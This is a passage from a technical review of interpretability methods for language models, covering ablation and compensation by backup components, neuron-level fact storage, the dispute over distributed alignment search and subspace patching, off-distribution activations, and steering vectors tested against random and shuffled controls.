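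Whether a component seems to matter can also depend on the output measure. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the model less likely to choose the correct name. If corruption has lowered that name's probability to 0.03, restoring such a head can lower it by at most 0.03 more. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. One of these heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it with this measure, but they detected it with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

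Probability also exaggerates changes when the two answers are about equally likely. With only two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the right answer's probability from 27% to 73% if the difference starts at −1, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% if it starts at −6. Heimersheim and Nanda usually trust the logit difference most, but they warn that damage to the model can look like recovery. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. An edit that damages the model so badly that both answers become equally likely brings the difference to 0, which counts as closing half the gap. Checking each answer's logit separately exposes the mistake.

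### Compensation by later layers

A network's later layers can make up for the loss of a component within the same run. The name movers are the best-known example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A test of necessity that removed only the three name movers would therefore badly underestimate their importance.

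When one component of a network is removed, others can compensate for the loss, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, they found that compensation made up about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a component that adds 10 to a logit lowers the logit by only 3. Researchers could correct for a constant rate, but a later study by Rushing and Nanda found that compensation was noisy and probably due to several mechanisms.

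Removing one component at a time can miss the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable in the intact model from a component that does nothing, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed. Their method measures the effect of removing each head from the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depth, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just detecting damage to the model.

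The word "backup" suggests a spare part that switches on after a failure. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are at work all along. In four language models judging true and false statements, they found one or two "core" neurons whose reversal removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict as they varied the dose λ on the core. For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a straight line:

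E(λ) = own + γλ

A part that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses, and these also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a median error of 9% of the response range. In 52 of the 68 cases γ was negative, so the later part opposes the core's signal and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these parts counterweights. One in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 at a strong enough dose.

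This account can fit a backup that seems dormant. If own = 2 and γ = −2, the part contributes 0 in the intact model, where its own support and its opposition to the core cancel out, and 2 once the core's signal is gone. It is unclear whether every backup works this way, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, and the straight line holds only within the natural range. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two kinds of response to removing ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M, another language model. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so that response must depend at least partly on other routes.

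Counterweights also make a successful removal harder to interpret. Removing one strengthens the right verdict, but the part may only be moderating a signal from elsewhere rather than representing falsehood or error.

### How many neurons a fact takes

Even without compensation, removing one neuron may reveal little if the model spreads a fact over many. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is distributed but still readable. One of them may have been contributing even if the model still answers correctly without it.

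The neurons also contribute to more than one fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. Silencing it might damage either answer, but that damage wouldn't show that the neuron represents Gospel authorship.

Other experiments seem to need far fewer neurons. The company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B while the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz investigated how many neurons such a change requires in three smaller models, using two-step questions such as who killed the father of the film's main character, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone ("Who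 is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that reversed the preference had one to eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it, so neither was necessary for the reversal. This was much more common when the original preference was weak. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the other 13. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.) The number of neurons needed to change an answer therefore partly measures how close the model already was to changing it.

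The effect was not entirely specific to Simba. Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, typically by 85% to 92%. Some of the change came from disrupting the right answer, though copying from the matching first step also raised the score of the intermediate answer.

### Directions that steer but fail the removal test

Researchers often test a direction only by adding it, which tests sufficiency. In 2026 an independent researcher also tested necessity, using directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several language models. Two methods of finding a direction, applied to four combinations of model and behaviour, gave eight cases. Adding the direction changed the behaviour in all eight, but removing the component along it reduced the behaviour in only four. A fifth direction passed the removal test at just one of four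 training checkpoints.

Adding a direction can produce a behaviour even when removing that direction doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the network uses a unit vector c, but the researcher has found a unit vector v that mixes c with something unrelated, such as formality, with v·c = 0.5. Adding αv raises the component along c by 0.5α, so a large enough α can produce any effect that c can. Removal can't be scaled up in this way. If the activation is a multiple of c, removing its component along v leaves 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the original strength along c, and the behaviour may survive.

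One method finds a direction for a behaviour by taking the difference between average activations with and without it. This difference also includes anything else that differs between the two groups of prompts. In Gemma-2, removing a refusal direction found this way raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing the direction after correcting it for the largest source of variation within each group lowered the rate by 17 points.

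The removal test is a useful addition, but if removing a direction leaves the output unchanged, that doesn't prove that the network ignores the direction, since later layers may rebuild the signal. A change in the output doesn't establish what the direction represents either, because projection sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, which may remove a constant that the network relies on.

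### What an average over prompts can hide

Most of these results are averages over prompts. Suppose removing a component lowers the logit difference by 4 on one prompt in twenty and has no effect on the others. The average drop is 0.2, the same as for a component that lowers the difference by 0.2 on every prompt. A researcher who ignores small averages will discard a component that is essential for one kind of input.

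Yavuz's two-step questions provide a real example. In Qwen3-1.7B, intervening on the neurons chosen for a question typically lowered the margin by 152% on that question, more than enough to reverse the preference, but by only 18% on the others. Averaged over all eleven questions, the effect would be roughly 30%, and the neurons would look like minor contributors to every question.

The opposite error is to assume that an effect on some prompts holds for all of them. The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to break activations into simpler parts) that seemed important for the John-and-Mary task as a whole. Checking when the feature was active showed that it played a role only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary … John", and not in "Mary and John … John".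 The average effect was accurate, but the label "indirect-object feature" was too broad.

Averages can also hide effects of opposite sign. The same note describes adding a steering vector to a model answering questions about gun rights. As the vector's strength increased, the average moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the other way. The note recommends reporting the spread of effects along with the average. Splitting the prompts into groups can help explain the spread, but a researcher who tries many groupings will eventually find one that fits by chance, so it is safer to choose the groups before looking at the results.

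## Swapping one direction between two inputs: the dispute over false discoveries

Copying a whole activation from one run into another transfers all the information in it, so a successful copy shows only that something in it matters. Subspace patching swaps only one direction or a few. For a single direction v, it adds only (v·h(source) − v·h(base))v to the base run's activation.

The swap sets v·h to a value that a real input produced, so it seems to avoid the problem with setting activations to zero. It can still change the output as predicted along a direction that the network may not use on ordinary inputs, and researchers disagree about whether such a result is a false discovery.

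### How an algorithm learns which direction to swap

Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the experimenter rarely knows in advance which direction to try. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns one from examples. The experimenter first guesses a simple program that the model might be carrying out (an approach called causal abstraction) and picks a variable that the program computes on the way to its answer. The experimenter then uses the program to predict what the model should output if this variable took its value from the source prompt and everything else stayed as in the base prompt. DAS starts with a random direction, makes the swap on many pairs of prompts, and uses gradient descent to adjust the direction so that the predicted answers become more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.

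The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. If the model does so on 85 of 100 new pairs, the score is 85%.

A probe is fitted to the information in the activations, so it can find a direction that has no effect when edited, like the birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B. Because DAS is fitted to the effect of the edit, it won't find an inert direction if an effective one is available, but nothing in the method favors the direction that the network itself uses.

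### A swap that works along an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a successful swap can mislead. For a swap along v to succeed, the value of v·h must differ between the two prompts, or the swap changes nothing, and a change along v must be able to change the output. A direction that the network uses to represent the concept has both properties. But v can also have both if it combines two unrelated directions that each supply one.

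Let n be a direction that tracks the concept but that all later computation ignores. Let d be a direction that could move the output but has the same value on all ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call n disconnected and d dormant. Suppose n and d are at right angles, and take v = (n + d)/√2. If the two activations differ by Δ along n, they differ by Δ/√2 along v, and the swap adds

(Δ/√2)v = (Δ/2)n + (Δ/2)d

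The first term doesn't affect the output, but the second changes it by moving the activation along d, where it never normally goes. Swapping along n alone would therefore not change the output. Neither would swapping along d alone, which leaves the activation unchanged. For v = n cos α + d sin α, the shift along d is Δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, when v is an equal mixture of n and d.

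Their toy network, for example, multiplies an input x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), then combines these with the weights (0, 2, 1) to get the output, 0 + 0 + x = x. The first hidden number equals x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would strongly affect the output. The third equals x and determines the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

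| Direction swapped | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap leaves the third number at its base value and produces the right output by setting the second to 2. It works equally well for every other pair of inputs. Interchange accuracy would be perfect for both successful directions, so an experimenter couldn't use it to determine which of them carries x.

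### The name task in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues returned to the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small to test whether this happens in a trained language model. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal marking which position to avoid. If the sentence opens with "John and Mary" and then repeats "John", the signal amounts to "not the first name", so the model outputs "Mary". If the sentence opens with "Mary and John" instead, the signal becomes "not the second name", and the model still outputs "Mary". Copying only this signal from the second prompt into the first should therefore make the model avoid "Mary" and output "John".

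They trained DAS to find the signal both in the residual stream after layer 8, where it should be, and inside layer 8's MLP, which had not seemed to contribute to the task. They then measured what percentage of the original logit difference between the two names each swap removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the wrong name tends to have the higher logit. All tests used names and sentence templates not used to train DAS.

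The MLP also allows a check for disconnected directions. Its 3,072 hidden activations reach the rest of the model only through a weight matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect. Makelov and colleagues split each learned direction into a part inside this null space and a part outside it, and patched along each part separately. In the residual stream, every direction affects something downstream, so they counted a direction as disconnected there if it had no effect on the three name movers' queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends).

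| What was swapped | Logit difference removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping only one direction of that activation removed almost half of its preference for that name. Most of this effect vanished when the swap left out the part of the direction that cannot itself affect the layer's output. The one-direction swap also made the layer's output differ strongly between the two name orders along the direction to which the name movers are most sensitive, where it had barely differed before.

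By contrast, the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without the ignored part. Its cosine similarity with the direction the name movers are most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that supply the position signal also write to it. This evidence connects the direction to both the heads that produce the signal and the heads that use it, which a successful swap alone doesn't do.

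Makelov and colleagues expected a larger subspace to have the same problem. When they let DAS choose 100 dimensions in the MLP instead of one, the swap removed 62% of the logit difference and interchange accuracy rose to 13%. But a subspace can combine a misleading direction with others that hardly vary with the concept, and the swap will work as before.

They also argue that the conditions for a false discovery exist in almost any MLP between a component that writes a signal to the residual stream and one that reads it. The MLP receives the signal as part of its input, so its hidden activations differ with the concept, including in the null space. Its output weights can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some pattern of hidden activations would imitate the signal. Neither fact depends on what the layer learned in training. In a further test, they trained DAS on an MLP with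 random weights, then took the change that the swap caused in its output and added it to the real layer's output. The direction they found reduced the logit difference more than the one from the trained MLP.

### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about fact editing. ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by adding a small correction to an MLP's output weights:

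W → W + abᵀ

The correction adds (b·h)a to the layer's output for a hidden activation h, so it reads from one direction, b, and writes to another, a. Meng and colleagues had used activation patching to find where a model stores facts, and then edited the model there. But Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that such edits can succeed in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored.

A swap along v has almost the same form. It changes the layer's output along Wv by an amount that depends on v·h. If v is partly in the null space, that part can respond to the subject ("Eiffel Tower") without affecting the rest of the model, while the other part produces the new answer ("Rome"). Makelov and colleagues looked for edits along a single direction that reproduced ROME's corrections in GPT-2 XL, and found close matches in layers 20 to 35. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new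 answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. Without the null-space part, every score was below 0.001.

If the only goal is to change the answer, an edit that works through a previously idle pathway is acceptable. But its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact, because the edit itself can create the connection that changes the answer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

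Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), five of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these results as discoveries about how networks distribute information over many neurons.

Their main argument turns the null-space test on the toy network's faithful direction, (0, 0, 1). The output depends only on the hidden numbers' component along (0, 2, 1), so the faithful direction splits into

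(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

where the output ignores the first part. Patching along the second part alone, again with inputs 1 and 5, adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the hidden numbers. The output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. By the test that condemned the MLP direction, the direction that carries x is an illusion too.

Wu and colleagues argue more generally that ordinary inputs move a network's activations along certain directions, and that nothing in training keeps these directions at right angles to the next layer's null space. Faithful directions will therefore often have a component in that null space, and even swapping the whole activation copies differences that have no effect on later layers. They agree that the pattern found in the MLP will be common, but attribute it to geometry.

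The toy network also has more than one reasonable description. Rotating the first two hidden numbers by 45 degrees makes the three contributions to the output x, −x and x. The first direction, the supposedly false one, then carries x and affects the output, but the second cancels its effect. Swapping only the first contribution breaks the cancellation. On this view, the swap has revealed two copies of x that normally offset each other, as well as the copy in the third number.

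Wu and colleagues' remaining objections concern the experiments in trained models. GPT-2 solves the name task 91.6% of the time, so they read an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. In earlier work on a larger model, they had found scores of about 85%. They also distrust the share of the logit difference removed, because it can be large even when the model's output barely changes. For example, an edit that lowers the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half the logit difference without changing the model's answer.

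In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to swap facts in GPT-2 XL, learning a new direction for each pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return one fixed answer, which many directions could do. They would train a direction on many facts and test it on others. Makelov and colleagues also supported their account by plotting how activations vary along each part of the MLP direction. Wu and colleagues point out that such correlations can't establish what causes the output.

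### Which objections hold

The 20% result is less damaging than it looks, because it comes from using a vector of the wrong length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, but the readable part of the faithful direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the whole effect, giving an output of 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but that is wrong for this network.

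Even with the correction, the null-space test fails to separate the two directions. Their readable parts differ only in length, so when those parts are rescaled to length 1, the supposedly false direction keeps its whole effect, just as the faithful one does. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the faithful direction. The test therefore either passes both directions or ranks the supposedly false one higher, so Wu and colleagues are right that a null-space part can't define a false discovery.

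They are also right that the toy network can't settle the matter. Makelov and colleagues had noted that in a suitably rotated basis the false direction is the only one that carries x to the output. In that basis the faithful direction, (0, 0, 1), is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Calling one of them false requires a reason to prefer the original three numbers as units of explanation. For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues appeal to the boundaries between heads and MLPs, because these components seem to do different kinds of work. This reason is sensible, but it is a judgement about how to divide up a network, and the swap does not establish it.

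The objection to the fact-swapping experiment also holds, because a direction learned from a single pair of facts and tested on that pair provides little evidence about facts in general. The comparison with ROME is better supported because it starts from edits that another method produced.

Makelov and colleagues have the better case on interchange accuracy. A score near zero at one site doesn't show that the site contributes nothing, because a signal can have several sources, and editing one of them may have a real effect without reversing the answer. In Wu and colleagues' own rerun of the name task, interchange accuracy rose across layer 8, from about 11% at its input to 69% at its output, and their results suggest that the layer's attention heads were largely responsible. Yet when they trained DAS on each head separately, every head scored 0%.

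The warning about the logit difference is valid when the difference starts near zero, but here it started at about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of the difference lowers that ratio to about 6.5. This is a substantial change, but a researcher who looked only at interchange accuracy would be unlikely to conclude from it that the MLP contains the position signal.

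The best evidence that the model does not normally use the MLP direction comes from the whole-layer comparison and the random weights. If the layer normally passed on the position signal, swapping all of it should have moved the answer towards the wrong name, but it did not. Two strong signals in the layer could be cancelling each other, as in the rotated toy network, and the counterweights in the previous section showed that partial cancellation does occur in language models. But to explain these results, the cancellation would have to be nearly perfect in almost every MLP between a writer and a reader, and it would have to occur with random weights too. DAS more likely created a new pathway than found an existing one.

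Both sides can accept that the swap pushes GPT-2 towards the answer it would give if the names had changed places. But this shows only what the edit does, and the evidence here suggests that GPT-2 does not rely on the direction without the edit.

### When part of an activation does more than the whole

The comparison with the whole activation works at other sites too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that if an activation is split into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each one add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole activation, and exactly in a linear network. For the toy network with inputs 1 and 5, swapping the whole activation raises the output by 4. The false direction contributes 4, the direction perpendicular to it within the first two numbers contributes −4, and the third number contributes 4. One direction can therefore have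 a larger effect than the whole activation only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

Some training objectives favor such directions. If DAS is trained to move the output as far as possible, the best direction in the toy network raises it from 1 to about 9.3, well past the correct value of 5. The usual objective, which rewards a higher probability for the predicted answer, also favors larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this objective in fourteen language models, at the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Swapping along the learned direction typically had 1.6 to 3.0 times that effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, the typical result was within 3% of it.

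Earlier in the network, they compared swapping the learned direction with swapping the whole state at 18,221 sites in six small models. Swapping the direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though swapping the whole state did not significantly shift the output in the expected way. Most of these effects were small, but about one in ten exceeded 43% of the effect of changing the input.

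When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, swapping the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved its verdict by 9% of the full effect, while swapping only the learned direction moved it by 86%. Nearly all of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention patterns after that point at their base values. Swapping the learned direction had made the last word attend to the verb more than it normally would. Testing on new examples doesn't expose this error, because a direction can produce the same artificial shift in all of them.

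A direction isn't necessarily useless if swapping it has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. In the name task, swapping the well-supported residual-stream direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Producing the right effect doesn't prove that a direction is faithful, either. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 would do equally well on an objective that aims for an output of 5.

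Another option is to choose directions without looking at the effect of a swap. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that carry as little information about each other as possible. The false direction in the toy network would fail this requirement, because x sets both the value along it and the value along the perpendicular direction within the first two numbers. The argument is plausible, but the network may not use a subspace just because it is independent of the others, so the effect of swapping it still has to be tested.

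### Why swaps leave the natural range

In the toy network, every input produces hidden numbers of the form (x, 0, x). The false swap produces (3, 2, 1) and the faithful swap produces (1, 0, 5). No input can produce either one.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, explain why this is so common. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source activation is at (r, 0) and the base activation is at (0, r), both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from the source and keeping the second from the base gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge, even though each coordinate is within its natural range. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions (those without dents or holes) that contain the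 result of every such swap are boxes aligned with the coordinates.

They then checked three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They compared edited with natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. With all three methods, the edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. These swaps and edits were moderate in size, and none used a steering vector far larger than any natural change.

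Moving activations outside their natural range isn't always a problem. For instance, the change may lie in the null space of the next computation. Or suppose later layers depend only on a coordinate's sign, and the coordinate is 2 for one input and 7 for another. Swapping the values can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the network's output stays the same.

Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim. In the toy network, (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5) differ from the natural (5, 0, 5) only in ways that don't affect the output, so both are harmless if the claim is that the edited network outputs 5. But (3, 2, 1) is misleading if the claim is that the network normally uses its second hidden number to carry x.

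Grant and colleagues build a small network to show how an edit can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Four numbers feed three units, and each unit outputs zero unless its total input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural activations. The experimenter tries to move an activation from class B to class A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

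| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both edits as confirming that the added vector represents the difference between A and B. Even the average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a sum of zero, so the network would assign it to class B.

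An edit can also have effects that don't appear in the test. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, whose score depends on unit 3 and on a number from the surrounding context. With the first edited activation, the network still answers A when the context number is low, but it switches to C above 0.75. With unedited activations, it switches to C only above 1.25. An experimenter who tests only low values would conclude that the edit only turns B into A.

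### Training swaps to stay closer to natural activations

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they find natural inputs that have the combination of values the swap is meant to create, and average the activations those inputs produce. The penalty grows as the edited activation moves away from this average in distance or angle. A weight sets how much the penalty counts relative to getting the predicted answer.

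They first tried this on a 7-billion-parameter language model that earlier researchers had studied with DAS. With a small weight on the penalty, the edited activations moved closer to the natural ones and interchange accuracy did not fall. They then restricted the penalty to the directions DAS identifies as relevant, and tested this version on a small network trained to sort artificial data into ten classes. Two numbers determined the class, and sixteen others were noise. Training on the penalty alone, without rewarding the predicted answer, reduced the earth mover's distance along the two relevant numbers from 0.032 to 0.007. Interchange accuracy was 99.7% with ordinary DAS and 99.9% with the penalty.

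The more useful result came from a harder test, which applied directions learned on one group of classes to another group. There, the penalty gave higher interchange accuracy than ordinary DAS. Over 30 training runs, differences in how far the edits strayed from natural activations during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. This suggests that staying close to natural activations helps a direction generalise, at least in a simple artificial task.

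Grant and colleagues don't claim that the penalty rules out hidden pathways, since a small departure can still activate one. They also have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a tool that flags patched activations far from the natural range and treats those with large effects as potentially misleading. The penalty also needs natural examples of the intended combination. The language-model dataset contained few, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more.

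In the toy network, the natural target for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5). The penalty would favour the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, because swapping along it reaches that target exactly. The edit is natural and the output is correct, but the swap changes the first and third numbers together, so it can't show that the output depends only on the third.

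## Adding vectors with matched controls: tests of specificity

In an addition, the experimenter chooses a vector and a strength and adds their product to the activations, regardless of what the network was computing there. Unlike a swap, which sets the component along a direction to a value that some real input produced, an addition need not produce such a value. The result therefore means little without comparing it to the effects of adding other vectors.

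### How researchers build a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from only two prompts. They ran GPT-2 XL on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted one recording from the other. They then scaled the difference and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. With the vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The subtraction matters because it cancels what the two prompts have in common. In one of their examples, a vector made from "Love" alone had no useful effect.

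Contrastive activation addition, a later method, averages over many pairs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used 900 pairs for sycophancy, each pairing a question with a sycophantic answer and with the opposite answer:

v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

Other researchers use a probe's weights as the vector, or they keep the network's weights fixed and adjust an arbitrary starting vector by gradient descent until the desired outputs become likely.

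These recipes guarantee different properties of v. Suppose v = m₊ − m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are the average activations on the positive and negative examples. Then v·m₊ − v·m₋ = v·v, which is positive unless the averages are equal, so the component along v is higher on average for the positive examples even if someone sorted the examples into the two groups at random. Testing whether v tracks the concept therefore requires new examples. Gradient descent, if it succeeds, guarantees that v has an effect on the training prompts, but v·h need not vary with the concept on ordinary inputs.

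The strength α can be compared across vectors or layers only if it is measured relative to the size of the activations. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activation, so a vector of length 10 added to activations of length 50 has a relative strength of 0.2. Turner and colleagues estimated that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, at the strength where it worked, was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Transformer layers rescale their input before using it, so about 90% of what the next layer received came from the added vector. This is far outside the natural range, but surprisingly, the model still wrote sentences.

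### A random vector that changed the output more

Turner and colleagues also tried a random vector. They drew its entries from a normal distribution, scaled it to the length of the anger vector at strength 1, and added it in the same place. The completions looked like ordinary GPT-2 text. At ten times that length, the completions shifted noticeably but remained about as coherent as before.

They then ran dozens of prompts and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each vector moved the next-token probabilities. This is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where q is a token's probability before the edit and p is its probability afterwards. The random vector consistently moved the probabilities more than the anger vector did.

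An invented case with three possible next words shows how that can happen.

| | Angry word | First neutral word | Second neutral word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0 |
| anger vector | 15% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 0.07 |
| random vector | 5% | 70% | 25% | 0.11 |

Adding the anger vector triples the chance of an angry word. Adding the random vector doesn't change that chance, but it produces a larger divergence by shifting probability between two words irrelevant to the test. Measuring meaning by the size of the effect would therefore wrongly rank the random vector above the anger vector.

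Turner and colleagues think their result suggests that the anger vector has more targeted effects. They may be right, but a small divergence is not evidence that the effects are targeted, since a vector in the null space would have a divergence of zero. The changes in individual token probabilities are better evidence. Adding a vector for weddings raised the probability of "bride" about fivefold, and most of the other large increases were also for words about weddings (the exceptions were "OG" and "08").

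### What each control rules out

Raj ran the fullest set of controls, on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (making things up). The outcome was the probability of the answer that displays the behaviour, out of two options. Raj chose layers and strengths on one set of questions, froze the 109 resulting settings, and tested them on another set against three kinds of control:

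- Random directions of equal length, which test whether the size of the push is enough.
- Vectors built from the same pairs of answers, but with the positive and negative answers swapped at random within pairs before averaging. These test whether any average of these texts would do.
- Random directions scaled until they disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. These test for general disruption, which equal length doesn't control for, as the anger experiment showed.

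On average, the real vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 in the intended direction. The average effect of each kind of control was close to zero.

That second figure is less informative than it looks. A random vector v is as likely as −v, and for a small edit their effects, α(g·v) and −α(g·v), cancel. The average would therefore be near zero even if every random direction had a large effect. The same is true of the shuffled vectors, because reversing every pair reverses the vector. A fairer test, which Raj also ran, compares each steering vector with the spread of its own controls. In one of these comparisons, the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 72.5% of settings. This is far more than expected by chance, but in over a quarter of settings the vector did not clearly outperform its controls. With 20 control directions per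 setting, the percentile is also a rough estimate.

Individual random directions can have effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from a category of story events labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the measured score by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. At the higher of these strengths, the real vector scored 33.9 points above the random direction when added and 24.9 points below it when subtracted. Compared with the unsteered model, adding the real vector raised the score by 26.1 points and subtracting it lowered the score by 32.7. The real vector clearly matters, but whether it works better when added or subtracted depends on the baseline. One random direction is also too few to show what random directions usually do.

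A vector chosen for its meaning can do only slightly better than a random vector of the same length. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) added vectors for particular languages to help models with mathematics problems in those languages. These vectors scored 65.87 on average, against 62.43 for random vectors of equal length, and did better in ten of twelve languages. On a second dataset, the random vectors all had length 1 and were not matched to the language vectors, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.

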